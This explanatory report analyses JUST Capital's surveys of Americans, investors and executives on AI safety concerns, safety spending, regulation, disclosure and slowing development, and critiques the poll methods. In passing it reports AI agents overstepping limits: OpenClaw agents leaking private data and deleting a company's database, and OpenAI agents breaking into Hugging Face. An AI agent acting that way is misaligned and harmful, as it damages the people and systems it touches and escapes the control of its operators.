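# JUST Capital's surveys of the public, investors and executives on AI safety

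## What is JUST Capital, and whom did it ask about AI?

JUST Capital is an American nonprofit that polls the public on how large companies should behave and scores those companies against the answers. Since autumn 2025 it has also run a quarterly survey about artificial intelligence (AI), asking US adults, professional investors and senior business executives similar questions. Much of the survey is about jobs, profits and the environment. The rest is about safety: how worried people are about accidents and misuse, what companies should spend to prevent them, and what the government should require. JUST Capital had published four rounds, or waves, by autumn 2026.

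### The organisation and its products

Paul Tudor Jones II, a billionaire hedge fund manager, founded JUST Capital with the publisher Arianna Huffington, the author Deepak Chopra and others. Fry's *Here's the one thing America agrees on* (2015), Chopra and Jones's *Delivering on JUST Capital* and JUST Capital's recent publications give the founding year as 2014, but an older JUST Capital fundraising page gives 2013. Martin Whittaker is the chief executive and signed a November 2026 column, *Americans worry capitalism won't work for them in the AI era* (2026), in that role. Dan Schulman, who runs the telecommunications company Verizon, chaired the board in November 2025, when JUST Capital announced six new directors.

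Jones was to provide most of the early money, an estimated $5 million to $6 million a year, according to Fortune (2015). JUST Capital would take no corporate donations, to avoid conflicts of interest, but it hoped to support itself eventually by selling companies tools for analysing their own results. It has since changed its position on corporate money. JUST Capital's *Final 2026 Ranking Methodology* (2026) says that its Independent Rankings Council, set up in 2022 to keep its scoring objective, matters even more as the organisation begins to "seek financial support from companies it ranks".

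JUST Capital is best known for its company rankings, which start from polling. For the 2024 edition, it asked 3,001 Americans to compare 20 business issues head to head, and used their choices to rank the issues by priority. It then assigned each issue to the group it most affects: workers, customers, communities, the environment, or shareholders. The polling also determines how much each issue counts towards a company's score, according to JUST Capital's *2025 Overall Rankings* (2025). The rankings cover the companies in the Russell 1000, an index of the largest companies on the US stock market. Goldman Sachs has launched an investment fund that uses this research to select companies.

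Just Intelligence, a newer online service, shows companies what the public expects of them and how they perform. Every company in the Russell 1000 can see some of its own results, while subscribers get the full figures and comparisons with their peers. When JUST Capital (2026) released the second version in February 2026, five Fortune 500 companies were using the paid product. JUST Capital described its role as changing from "an external evaluator to a performance partner" and said that its AI polling would feed into the service. It made the third wave's results available in Just Intelligence to all registered users.

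### What it asked in 2024

AI was only a small part of JUST Capital's polling in 2024. The main source is its *2024 Americans’ Views on Business Survey* (2024), an edition of its longest-running poll. The research firm SSRS surveyed 3,008 people, a representative sample of US adults, between 10 and 16 July 2024. JUST Capital also held six focus groups that year, with 35 participants in all.

AI came up in two questions. The first was about which problems in society corporate leaders can help to address. Using AI ethically ranked near the top, alongside reducing income inequality and ensuring equal pay for women, and above voting rights, reproductive rights and the stability of democracy. The second was about disclosure, the information companies publish about their own conduct. Demand for more disclosure had risen since 2023 in every category. Supporters of different parties agreed about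 disclosure on some subjects, including how companies deploy AI, but were much more divided over environmental impact and wages by demographic group.

Neither item measured how worried people were about AI accidents or misuse. The survey did not include investors or executives, and JUST Capital appears to have published no other poll on AI that year. JUST Capital released the results in October 2024 with *In Divisive Landscape, New Survey of American Public Sets Clear Direction* (2024) and promised further polling, but for its next company rankings. Its first comparison of the three groups' views on AI therefore dates from autumn 2025.

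### How it built the first wave

JUST Capital began with six focus groups, held over Zoom from 9 to 11 September 2025. Each had six members and lasted 75 minutes. Two groups came from the general public, two from workers at large companies, and two from workers aged 18 to 29. All participants had to have used AI and have some working knowledge of it.

The surveys followed between 27 September and 14 November. Investors and the public answered in overlapping periods, and corporate leaders a few weeks later. JUST Capital's *American Public, Investor, and Executive Perspectives on Responsible AI Deployment* (2025) sets out how it found each set of respondents:

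- **Investors.** JUST Capital surveyed people who had registered for the Robin Hood Investors Conference, a yearly event at which people from finance, technology, business and policy discuss investment ideas. It received 98 responses. Of these, 56 came from institutional investors, who manage money for bodies such as pension funds, and the other 42 from analysts and people in other jobs. The Robin Hood Foundation, the charity that hosts the conference, is another of Jones's foundations, as the University of Virginia's *Paul Tudor Jones* records.
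- **Public.** The polling company The Harris Poll surveyed 2,052 US adults online.
- **Corporate leaders.** Gerson Lehrman Group, a company that connects clients with paid experts, supplied 111 executives from organisations with at least 500 employees. Ninety-one held top posts such as chief executive or chief financial officer (the "C-suite"). The other 20 were senior executives with a say in how their organisation adopts AI.

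JUST Capital's staff also interviewed eight executives who worked closely on AI, for 45 minutes to an hour each. The report dates these interviews to November 2026, evidently a misprint for 2025. The interviews and focus groups provide quotations and context, while the percentages come only from the surveys.

JUST Capital (2025) published its findings from the public and investors on 28 October, three days before its survey of corporate leaders opened. The same release invited any corporate executive to take the survey through a link, although the later account of the method mentions only Gerson Lehrman Group as a source of executives. The combined report followed on 9 December, the same day as a news story about it, Newsio's *AI’s potential excites executives and investors but general public remains skeptical* (2025). JUST Capital announced the report in *Research Reveals Key Insights on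 Responsible Corporate AI Deployment* and committed to quarterly surveys through 2026 and beyond.

### The four waves

Three more waves followed, which JUST Capital describes in *Spring 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives* (2026), *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives* (2026) and *AI Safety Outranks Competitiveness as Top Concern* (2026). The waves' names follow the publication dates more closely than the interview dates. People answered the Spring 2026 survey in January, the Summer 2026 survey in April and the Fall 2026 survey in July.

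| Wave | Public (recruiter: The Harris Poll) | Investors | Corporate leaders (recruiter: Gerson Lehrman Group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall 2025 | 2,052 adults, 2–6 October 2025 | 98, from the Robin Hood Investors Conference, 27 September–10 October 2025 | 111, 31 October–14 November 2025 |
| Spring 2026 | 1,000 adults, 20–27 January 2026 | 100, through NewtonX, 20–26 January 2026 | 103, 19–22 January 2026 |
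| Summer 2026 | 1,000 adults, 20–27 April 2026 | 101 or 102, through NewtonX, 21–24 April 2026 | 105, 16–17 April 2026 |
| Fall 2026 | 1,000 adults, 20–27 July 2026 | 128, through NewtonX, 20–27 July 2026 | 104, 20–27 July 2026 |

The Summer 2026 report gives the number of investors as 102 in its introduction and 101 in its methodology. For Fall 2026, JUST Capital gave one set of dates for all three groups.

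For the second wave, JUST Capital found investors through NewtonX, a market research company that recruits professionals for business surveys, instead of the conference list. The mix of jobs was similar in both waves. Portfolio managers and directors at institutions made up 52% of the 100 investors in Spring 2026 and 49% in Summer. The rest were analysts and people in related jobs.

The other change was to who could take part in the public survey. In Fall 2025 any US adult could, but from Spring 2026 respondents had to use AI, at work or in private life, or have some interest in using it or learning about it. In Spring 72% of the people Harris screened qualified, which implies that it screened about 1,400 people to find 1,000. In Summer 80% qualified. JUST Capital's Fall 2026 release gives no equivalent figure, and describes the public sample only as 1,000 adults "aligned to population benchmarks".

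This screen removed people with no connection to AI, but not skeptics. Among those who qualified in Spring 2026, 34% described themselves as skeptical about AI and its daily uses, and 32% said they were excited about it. In the same report, JUST Capital warns that because of the two changes, comparisons with the first wave show only a general direction.

The same recruiter supplied the corporate leaders for every wave, but the share who were C-suite executives fell from 82% in each of the first two waves to 71% in Summer 2026 and 63% in Fall 2026. The rest were board members and other senior executives.

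JUST Capital also ran several polls in 2026 that covered only the public, so they cannot be used to compare the public with investors and corporate leaders. On 18 August it surveyed 1,000 adults about slowing AI development, and on 14 and 15 September it surveyed 2,000 about AI safety and China. In August it started a monthly National AI Monitor, in which about 1,000 adults describe how AI affects their own lives. JUST Capital's *Americans’ Views on Business 2026* (2026) continues the older general survey, with Harris in place of SSRS.

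### How to read the percentages

Ideally, a pollster studying a large population draws names at random, so that everyone has a known chance of selection. Most online polls instead use an opt-in sample, made up of people who volunteered or had already joined a survey panel. The conference attendees chose to answer a questionnaire before an event. The executives belonged to a network of people available for paid consultation, and Harris surveys people who have agreed to take part in online research.

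Pollsters try to correct an opt-in sample by weighting it. If young adults make up 15% of the respondents but 20% of the population, each young respondent is counted as more than one person and each of the others as less than one. Harris weighted its Spring and Summer samples to match the part of the US population that met the AI requirement. JUST Capital reports no weighting for investors or corporate leaders.

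The margin of error is the range within which chance alone could move a result if the sample were random. At the usual 95% level of confidence, the formula is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of respondents who gave a particular answer and n is the number of respondents. If half of 1,000 people choose an answer, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way. With 100 people, it is almost 10. The formula accounts only for random variation in who is sampled, not for the possibility that people who join panels, or who answer surveys about AI, think differently from those who do not.

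For the public, Harris reports a related figure, the Bayesian credible interval, which is a range that should contain the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model's assumptions hold. The interval was plus or minus 2.6 points in Fall 2025, 2.5 in Spring 2026 and 3 in Summer 2026. JUST Capital publishes no such range for the investors or the corporate leaders. JUST Capital said nobody could calculate a sampling error for its September poll on AI and China, which also used opt-in panels, because the sample was not random.

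Most of the figures on worry about AI come from questions that asked respondents to rate their concern about several issues from 1 to 10. JUST Capital calls those who answered 8, 9 or 10 "highly concerned" and reports their share. That share leaves out people who answered 7, who may still be quite worried, so if 53% of a group are highly concerned, the other 47% are not necessarily at ease.

In the first wave, respondents rated three issues on this scale. "Safety and security" meant preventing accidents, misuse or other harmful consequences of AI systems. "Social stability" covered lost jobs, lower wages and inequality. "Competition and growth" covered the possibility that the United States will fall behind in a global AI race. JUST Capital added environmental harm in Spring 2026. Respondents rate each issue separately, so they can give every issue a high score.

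Another question asks respondents to rank specific safety risks from most to least threatening, such as misinformation, malicious use and loss of control (people no longer being able to direct or stop an AI system). JUST Capital reports how many respondents ranked each risk first or second. In Spring 2026 it added inaccurate outputs, data security breaches, poor data governance and the erosion of human oversight, so respondents chose their top two from a longer list.

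## How worried is each group about AI safety, and how much do they want spent on it?

The three groups disagree much more about whether AI will benefit society than about whether its safety is a problem. In Fall 2025, 93% of corporate leaders, 80% of investors and 58% of the public expected AI to be a net positive for society within five years, a spread of 35 percentage points. The spread was only 16 points on concern about safety and security, and investors were more worried than the public.

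### The optimism gap

JUST Capital asked each group whether AI would be a net positive or negative. The later figures come from its *Spring 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026) and *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026).

| Expect AI to be a net positive | Fall 2025 | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 |
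|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate leaders | 93% | 90% | 90% |
| Investors | 80% | 94% | 76% |
| Public | 58% | 66% | 70% |

Corporate leaders' optimism hardly changed. They were even more optimistic about their own companies, where 98% expected a net benefit in Summer 2026. Investors' optimism rose by 14 points and then fell by 18. JUST Capital suggests that investors' enthusiasm peaked in Spring 2026, helped by the strong share prices of AI companies, and that problems with real deployments then made them more cautious. This explanation is a guess about motives, and the rise also coincided with the switch from conference guests to investors recruited by NewtonX.

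The share of the public that is optimistic about AI has risen in every wave, but the first increase, from 58% to 66%, may not reflect any change of mind. In Spring 2026, a new screen removed the roughly 28% of adults who had no connection to AI. Optimism among all adults could still have been 58% in January if it was 66% among those who passed the screen and about 37% among those who failed it (0.72 × 66 + 0.28 × 37 ≈ 58). People with no interest in AI could plausibly be that much less hopeful about it. The later rise, from 66% to 70%, is between two samples with the same screen.

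In the first two waves, the positive and negative answers add up to 100% in every group, so the results show nobody as undecided. Anyone who expects about equal benefits and harms is still counted as positive or negative.

In Summer 2026, 76% of investors expected AI to be good for society overall, but 78% also expected it to worsen social division and inequality. The groups differ most on economic benefits. In Fall 2025, 98% of corporate leaders and 94% of investors thought AI would make workers more productive, compared with 47% of the public. The public's figure rose to 60% in Spring 2026, then fell to 56% in Summer.

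### Concern about safety

The next table gives the share of each group who were highly concerned (8 or more out of 10) about each issue.

| Issue | Group | Fall 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | Investors | 62% | 50% |
| | Public | 53% | 47% |
| | Corporate leaders | 46% | 52% |
| Social stability | Investors | 58% | 38% |
| | Public | 48% | 43% |
| | Corporate leaders | 41% | 35% |
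| Environmental harm | Investors | not asked | 40% |
| | Public | not asked | 36% |
| | Corporate leaders | not asked | 43% |
| Competition and growth | Investors | 32% | 18% |
| | Public | 35% | 27% |
| | Corporate leaders | 26% | 32% |

Safety and security was the top AI concern for the public, investors and corporate leaders in both waves. Corporate leaders were the least worried about safety of the three groups in Fall 2025 and the most worried in Spring 2026, when all three were within 5 points of each other.

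Many investors and corporate leaders are both optimistic about AI and worried about its safety. In Fall 2025, 80% of investors were optimistic and 62% were highly concerned about safety. These shares add up to 142%, so at least 42% of investors must have been both. By the same arithmetic, at least 39% of corporate leaders were both. The minimum for the public is only 11%, although the true overlap could be much larger.

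In Summer 2026, investors' concern about safety returned to 62%, and their concern about social stability rose from 38% to 55%. JUST Capital links the change to three events earlier in the year:

- The AI developer Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it considered too dangerous to release, on 7 April.
- OpenClaw, open-source software for AI agents that act by themselves, spread quickly, and users documented leaks of private data and the deletion of a company's working database.
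- Investors widely read the Citrini memo, a speculative account of how AI could damage the economy.

The timing fits, since the investors answered between 21 and 24 April. But the memo was about the economy, so it would better explain the rise in concern about social stability, the larger of the two increases. JUST Capital offers no evidence that the investors had these events in mind.

Safety and security was still the top issue for all three groups in that wave. Among investors, 20% were concerned about competition, less than a third of the share concerned about safety. JUST Capital's *AI Safety Outranks Competitiveness as Top Concern Among American Public* (2026) reports that safety was the top concern in Fall 2026 for the public, investors and corporate leaders, ahead of competitiveness. The headline findings for Fall 2026 don't include percentages.

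The gap between concern about safety and concern about competition has changed less than the levels of concern. Among investors, concern about safety was 30 points higher in Fall 2025 and 32 points higher in Spring 2026. The gap was 18 and then 20 points for the public, and 20 points both times for corporate leaders. Comparing the two issues within a group is more reliable than comparing groups, because the gap is not affected if executives, for example, generally choose lower numbers than other people.

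The two items were not worded equivalently, however. The safety item was about "preventing" harm, so a respondent could score it high simply for thinking that prevention is important. The competition item was a prediction that the United States is not moving, or will not move, fast enough to win the global AI race. Someone who cares a great deal about winning but believes the country is already ahead would score it low. The results therefore show that fewer people worry about the United States falling behind, but not that people would give up an American lead for safety, because nobody had to choose between the two. JUST Capital came closer to suggesting such a preference in October 2025, when it contrasted the public's and investors' concern about accidents and misuse with the "recent emphasis on an AI race".

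The safety item is also broad, covering a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, a criminal who clones a voice to commit fraud, and a system that nobody can shut down. JUST Capital used a separate ranking question to find out which of these risks respondents had in mind.

### Which safety risks worry people most

In Fall 2025, JUST Capital surveyed investors and corporate leaders on five AI safety risks. Disinformation ranked in the top two for 66% of investors and 65% of corporate leaders, and malicious use did for 64% and 49%. Far fewer put loss of control (12% of investors and 21% of corporate leaders) or environmental impact (12% and 15%) in their top two.

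Each person fills two places, so the shares for all five risks must add up to 200%, an average of 40% per risk. The four shares above add up to 154% for investors and 150% for corporate leaders, leaving about 46% and 50% for the fifth risk. JUST Capital doesn't mention that risk when it discusses the ranking. If the published figures are right, corporate leaders worried about it as much as they did about malicious use.

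The public's answers were more even. Its top four risks averaged about 43%, which JUST Capital took as a sign that people "see all risks as equally important or concerning". TechRadar's *Corporate leaders and investors enthusiastic about AI*, a news story about the survey, repeats the claim that the public fears all the risks equally.

The arithmetic does not support that conclusion. Four risks at 43% take up 172 of the 200 points, so the remaining one had only about 28%. And if everyone had picked two risks at random, each would have come out at 40%, very close to the 43% that JUST Capital found. Even results could come from at least three kinds of public:

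- People who are seriously worried about every risk and find it hard to choose.
- People who have no strong view and choose more or less arbitrarily.
- People with strong but conflicting views. If a fifth of the public feared risks one and two, another fifth feared two and three, and so on round the list, every risk would score exactly 40%.

A ranking cannot show how worried people are, because a respondent who is very worried about all five risks and one who is indifferent to all five must each put two at the top. Separate ratings avoid this problem. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, a study for the research website Clearer Thinking, Travis M. had people rate their concern about 16 issues. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control were rated substantially more worrying, while most of the other issues clustered closely. This is some evidence that the public distinguishes between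 risks, at least at the top of a longer list.

JUST Capital's Spring 2026 survey listed seven risks, four of them new. Misinformation and malicious use remained the two top-ranked risks in every group. Loss of control "fell notably" in the ranking, and JUST Capital suggested that people were perhaps becoming more realistic about near-term risks and less focused on "abstract existential concerns".

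The new list could have produced that fall with no change in opinion. If each person chooses two risks, the average share is 40% with five risks on the list but about 29% with seven. (The 21 percentages that JUST Capital published for the three groups add up to 598%, close to the 600% that two choices per person would give.) If every share shrank in proportion, loss of control would have fallen from 12% to about 9% among investors and from 21% to 15% among corporate leaders. One of the new options, the erosion of human oversight, was also very similar to loss of control, so people afraid that humans will no longer be in charge of AI could have chosen it instead. And a risk that was fourth out of five can drop to seventh just because three of the additions rank above it.

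The Summer 2026 results also count against JUST Capital's explanation. Concern about loss of control had risen since the previous wave but still ranked low. JUST Capital also said the figures for misinformation and malicious use had "moderated" from their Fall 2025 peaks, but lengthening the list would lower those figures too.

Someone who ranks loss of control third can still be very afraid of it. In August 2026 JUST Capital asked the public what a pause or slowdown in AI development should address, and 20% named AI safety, defined as the risk of losing control or of AI causing harm. Only data privacy and security, at 21%, was more common. The definition of AI safety covers nearly any harm, so the share thinking specifically of lost control is unknown. A few people were worried about it that autumn, including a 65-year-old woman who said "I don't think it can be controlled" in JUST Capital's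 monthly survey of Americans' experience with AI.

### How much companies should spend on safety

JUST Capital also asked what percentage of a company's AI investment should go to safety. In Fall 2025, most of the public and 57% of investors chose more than 5%, while corporate leaders were more likely to choose between 1% and 5%.

In Spring 2026, 59% of the public, 49% of investors and 30% of corporate leaders wanted companies to spend more than 5% on AI safety. Most of the rest chose "up to 5%" (25% of the public, 51% of investors and 66% of corporate leaders). Almost nobody in any group thought companies should spend nothing. About 15% of the public gave no figure. Among members of the public who chose one of the two main answers, 70% wanted more than 5%, so the gap with corporate leaders is wider than the overall percentages show.

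In Summer 2026, the public's figure was again 59%, and investors' was 56%. JUST Capital described the results as roughly stable since Fall 2025, although the share of corporate leaders choosing up to 5% had fallen by 12 points in three months, to 54%. When investors' support for spending more than 5% fell by 8 points between the first two waves, JUST Capital had called it "a modest but real recalibration", and most of that fall disappeared in the next wave. For Fall 2026, JUST Capital reported that expectations about safety spending still diverged.

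The meaning of the first wave's gap depends on which question the corporate leaders answered. In December 2025 JUST Capital contrasted what investors and the public expected companies to spend, more than 5%, with the 1% to 5% that corporate leaders "say they plan to allocate". What an executive plans to spend can differ from what they think companies should spend. They might think 8% would be right but have a budget for only 3%. However, the chart in the full JUST Capital report labels all three groups' answers as the percentage that companies "should spend". Either the executives answered a different question from everyone else, or JUST Capital described their opinions as plans.

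The later reports use "should" for all three groups, so the gap in Spring and Summer 2026 is more clearly a difference of opinion. But JUST Capital's Summer 2026 report is still inconsistent on a similar question, about spending on workers who lose their jobs to AI. It describes the same 17% of corporate leaders as "willing to dedicate" more than 5% in one place, and as believing that companies should spend that much in another.

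The percentages also have different bases. In Fall 2025 the label was "total AI investment", but from Spring 2026 it excluded infrastructure, such as data centres and the computer chips inside them. If a company spends $100 million on AI, including $70 million on infrastructure, 5% is $5 million under the first label and $1.5 million under the second. The change makes little difference for a company that mainly pays for AI software, but a large one for a company that builds data centres. Two people who answered "more than 5%" in Fall 2025 and Spring 2026 could therefore want very different amounts spent.

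"More than 5%" covers a wide range, from people who want 6% to people who want half the budget. It is also unclear what counts as safety spending. The head of technology at a medical device manufacturer told JUST Capital that investment in safety had risen significantly from year to year, but could not give a percentage. The executive said the money was for securing the company's internal design documents when it used them to train AI, and for knowing where the data went. A member of the public who asks for more safety spending may be thinking of something quite different, such as preventing scams.

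## Do the groups want regulation, accountability and a slower pace?

Most investors, corporate leaders and members of the public want more regulation of AI, but which group wants it most depends on the question. In Fall 2025, the public supported a wider range of government policies than the other two groups did. A few months later, investors and corporate leaders were about 20 percentage points more likely than the public to want AI to receive more oversight than social media did. JUST Capital has asked only the public whether AI development should slow down.

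### Policies that could slow innovation

In the first wave, JUST Capital listed several policies and asked all three groups whether the government should adopt them "even if they may slow business innovation or increase cost". A majority of the public supported each policy, with support ranging from 58% to 76% according to the report's summary and from 55% to 76% according to its main text.

Investors and corporate leaders were more selective. At least 79% supported policies against misinformation, and 72% supported measures such as content protection or watermarking, which marks material as AI-generated. They were less keen on taxing AI use or the profits from it, or on giving extended financial support to workers who lose their jobs to AI.

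JUST Capital concluded that the public favours broader regulation, but the public was not keener than investors and corporate leaders on every rule. Those two groups were at least as keen to act on misinformation as the public was on any listed policy, none of which had the support of more than 76% of the public. The policies they liked less were mostly ones that businesses might have to pay for.

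This question is the closest the 2025 survey comes to measuring whether people would give up speed for safety, but it doesn't measure that well. Respondents didn't have to decide how much delay they would accept, so someone who would tolerate a month's delay but not a year's could still agree with a policy. The wording also combines slower innovation with higher costs, which are different sacrifices. And some of the policies, such as taxes and aid for displaced workers, would do little to prevent accidents or misuse.

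### More oversight than social media

In Spring 2026, JUST Capital asked whether AI should face more regulatory oversight than social media, about the same, or less. Some 79% of investors, 78% of corporate leaders and 59% of the public answered "more". JUST Capital called the result "somewhat counterintuitive" because investors and executives have the most direct economic interest in AI. It suggested they may prefer clear rules and a level playing field to the ambiguity of early efforts to regulate social media.

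That is plausible, because a company that takes expensive precautions can lose business to a rival that does not, unless the law requires both to take them. But JUST Capital offers no evidence about respondents' reasons, and there are other explanations.

The simplest explanation is that the two waves asked about different things. The Fall 2025 question named policies, some of them expensive for business, and mentioned their costs. The Spring 2026 question mentioned neither. An executive could oppose a tax on AI and still want more oversight than social media had, so the answers could differ without anyone changing their mind. Other answers from Spring 2026 fit this. Only 53% of corporate leaders thought companies should pay local taxes without special breaks, compared with 75% of investors and 78% of the public. Yet 74% of corporate leaders thought companies should pay the full electricity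 costs of AI infrastructure, an expense that would fall mainly on the companies that run data centres.

Because the survey compares AI with social media, the answers also depend on how heavily people think the government regulates social media. Suppose two people both want a safety test before every release of an AI model. The one who thinks social media is barely regulated would answer "more", while the one who thinks it is already heavily regulated would answer "about the same". Investors and executives may be more likely than the public to think social media is lightly regulated, but JUST Capital reports no question about that.

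Other polling suggests that the comparison with social media lowered the public's figure. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June survey in which 89% of US adults supported independent review of the most powerful AI systems before deployment, and 80% supported letting the federal government block a risky system. Given that support, 59% is a surprisingly low share to want more oversight than social media received, unless many people thought social media was already strictly controlled or wanted it to be.

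A third possible explanation, that the new screen for the public survey left out people more likely to want stricter rules, could account for only part of the gap. The screen removed about 28% of adults. Even if all of them had answered "more", the public's figure would have been about 70% (0.72 × 59 + 28), still below the other groups. The screen may even have raised the public's figure. JUST Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) describes an August poll in which people who used AI less often were less likely to support slowing its development and more likely to be unsure.

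Some respondents in January may also have chosen "about the same" because they had no opinion, as the published answers include no "not sure" option. Members of the public are probably more likely than AI investors or executives to have no opinion.

Chance is unlikely to explain the 20-point gap between the public and investors in Spring 2026. With samples of 1,000 and 100, the margin of error on the gap would be 8 or 9 points if the samples were random. The surveys asked different questions, which probably explains most of the apparent reversal since Fall 2025, but the data are not enough to separate the possible causes of the Spring 2026 gap. JUST Capital planned to keep tracking the question, but its Summer 2026 report includes no new result for it.

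### Who is responsible for safety

In Fall 2025, both the public and corporate leaders divided responsibility for the safe use of AI among several groups, including companies and governments. In the same wave, 81% of the public agreed that the chief executives of large companies have a role to play in addressing the ethical use of AI.

In Fall 2026, according to JUST Capital, the public held developers, which build AI systems, and deployers, which use them in their own work and products, almost equally responsible for AI safety. If an insurer's chatbot gave a customer dangerous advice, for example, the insurer could not expect the public to blame only the chatbot's developer. This headline finding comes without percentages, so readers can't tell whether, say, 80% of people held each kind of company highly responsible or only 40% did.

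One engineer at a manufacturing company had expressed a similar view in JUST Capital's 2025 interviews. "The company is ultimately responsible," the engineer said, even if its contract with an AI provider protects it from losses. The engineer thought this was why many companies were adopting AI slowly.

JUST Capital also examined what companies tell the public about their use of AI. Between March and August 2026 it searched company materials and reputable news reports for 1,002 large US companies, including the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. For each company it recorded whether there was any public information in nine areas:

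| Area | Companies with public information |
|---|---|
| Board oversight of AI | 26% |
| Policy on protecting personal data | 23% |
| Policy on human oversight of AI | 14% |
| AI training for employees | 13% |
| Policy on preventing harm, deception or manipulation | 10% |
| Investment to help communities adapt to AI | 9% |
| A top executive responsible for AI | 7% |
| Effects of AI on the company's jobs | 5% |
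| Commitment against mass surveillance and misuse of personal data | 1% |

Almost exactly half of the companies, 498, had no information in any of the nine areas, and 244 more had information in only one. Only the software company Salesforce had information in all nine. Technology companies averaged about two areas each, more than twice the average in other industries, but 31% of them had none.

JUST Capital deliberately used broad criteria, so strict marking does not explain these low scores. A company could get credit for human oversight, for instance, just by mentioning it in its AI policy. A high score is therefore weak evidence of safe conduct, since a sentence in a policy can count as much as a well-funded safety team.

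A low score does not prove that a company is careless, either. Some companies may have rules they do not publish, and others may hardly use AI. The item on jobs counts only companies that have publicly linked layoffs, lost roles or new roles to AI in the past year. A company where AI has changed no jobs would score zero on that item, however open it was.

JUST Capital's *New Research Reveals How Public Expectations on AI Are Shifting* (April 2026) gave a more favourable figure, reporting that 37% of 110 companies disclosed principles or guidelines for responsible AI. The August figures do not show a decline, because the earlier 37% is within the range they allow and came from a much smaller set of companies. Three of the nine areas concern the content of a company's AI policy, and the share of companies that met at least one of these must be between 23% (if the same companies account for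 all three) and 47% (if none overlap).

The review also leaves out some information that people want. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that 76% of Americans wanted companies to disclose when AI makes decisions about customers. None of JUST Capital's nine areas covers that or how much a company spends on AI safety.

### Slowing AI development

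On 18 August 2026, JUST Capital asked US adults whether they would support a pause or slowdown in AI development to allow more careful checks on each new model. Overall, 72% said they would, half of them strongly. This sample did not exclude people with no interest in AI.

Support was 78% both among people who used AI every day and among those who used it a few times a week, but 49% of the daily users were strongly in favour, compared with 29% of the second group. Daily users were also more likely than the public overall to call each of five possible downsides of a pause "a major problem". They may have thought harder about both the risks of AI and the costs of slowing it, or they may just be more likely to choose emphatic answers.

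The public's most common concern about a slowdown was the loss of US technological or military dominance, which 40% called a major problem. It was followed by difficulty in getting AI companies abroad to cooperate (35%), competition from Chinese models (33%), job losses at AI companies and the businesses that build their infrastructure (30%), and a broader economic downturn (26%). Since 72% supported a slowdown, at least 12% of the public must have both supported one and considered the loss of dominance a major problem. JUST Capital did not ask these people whether they would still support a slowdown if it meant the United States would lose its lead.

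The question gave a reason for slowing down but mentioned no downside, which probably raised support. It also combined a pause with a slowdown, so people who wanted slightly longer testing could give the same answer as people who wanted all development to stop. Among those in favour, 23% named no specific concern that they wanted a pause to address.

A slowdown would increase the public's trust in AI only a little. While 55% said it would increase their trust in AI models, only 17% said it would do so "a lot". The figures for trust in AI companies were similar, at 51% and 18%. Of those who said a pause would make no difference, 43% said this was because they would still distrust AI.

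The public had no clear favourite to monitor AI safety. The largest share, 23%, chose a federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. Another 18% chose a coalition of AI technology leaders, 13% an international board of industry experts, and 11% an association of industry leaders overseen by Congress. In total, 42% chose a body made up of people from industry, while 20% were unsure.

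That total is partly a result of the options, since three of the five named bodies were made up of people from industry and none consisted of independent scientists. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked who should determine how advanced AI is developed. International scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations all ranked above the companies developing it. JUST Capital's poll had no clear favourite, and *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) also found little agreement among registered voters about who should regulate AI.

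JUST Capital has not published equivalent answers from investors or corporate leaders, and the public's support for a slowdown is a poor guide to their views. Investors have a lot of money to lose from a slowdown, since AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026) identifies optimism about AI as the main driver of stock market gains over the previous year. An investor can want companies to spend more on safety and still oppose a delay that would reduce the value of their shares.

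JUST Capital concluded from its September poll on AI and China that Americans want the United States and China to work together on AI safety. The published headline includes no percentages, but the conclusion is consistent with earlier Gallup research, which found majority support for cooperation between countries on AI development. People can favour cooperation on safety and still want the United States to stay ahead.

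### Results from other pollsters

Several other organisations asked Americans about the pace of AI in autumn 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options for what AI companies should do. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) distinguished slowing development from stopping it. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) covers a poll by the news agency Reuters and the research company Ipsos. Ortutay and Sanders' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) covers a poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) that asked about the current pace of AI development.

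| Pollster and date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| JUST Capital, August | Support for pausing or slowing development so that each release can be evaluated more carefully | 72% in favour |
| CBS News, September | Whether to slow or stop AI development | Americans want to slow it but not stop it |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September | Whether slowing AI development would be good | More than half said yes |
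| Quinnipiac, September | What US companies should do, with four options | 30% stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated; 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC, October | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slow or about right | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

The majority in favour of a slower pace therefore does not depend on JUST Capital's wording or its online panel, although its size varies with the question. AP-NORC offered "about right" as a middle answer, and 27% chose it. It also asked people only to judge the speed, and some who think AI is moving too fast may not want anyone to slow it down.

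Support for a complete stop is much weaker. Quinnipiac's results suggest that many of the 72% in JUST Capital's survey would choose a slowdown over a pause if the question separated the two. The Future of Life Institute found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe, but respondents who can only support or oppose a pause may support it because it is the closest option to the slowdown they want.

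Regulation is even more popular. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. The wording is similar to JUST Capital's Fall 2025 question, yet support was 10 points higher than for any policy on JUST Capital's list. Quinnipiac asked about safety standards for developers, not taxes or aid to workers. Public fears had also increased before Quinnipiac's poll because OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July.

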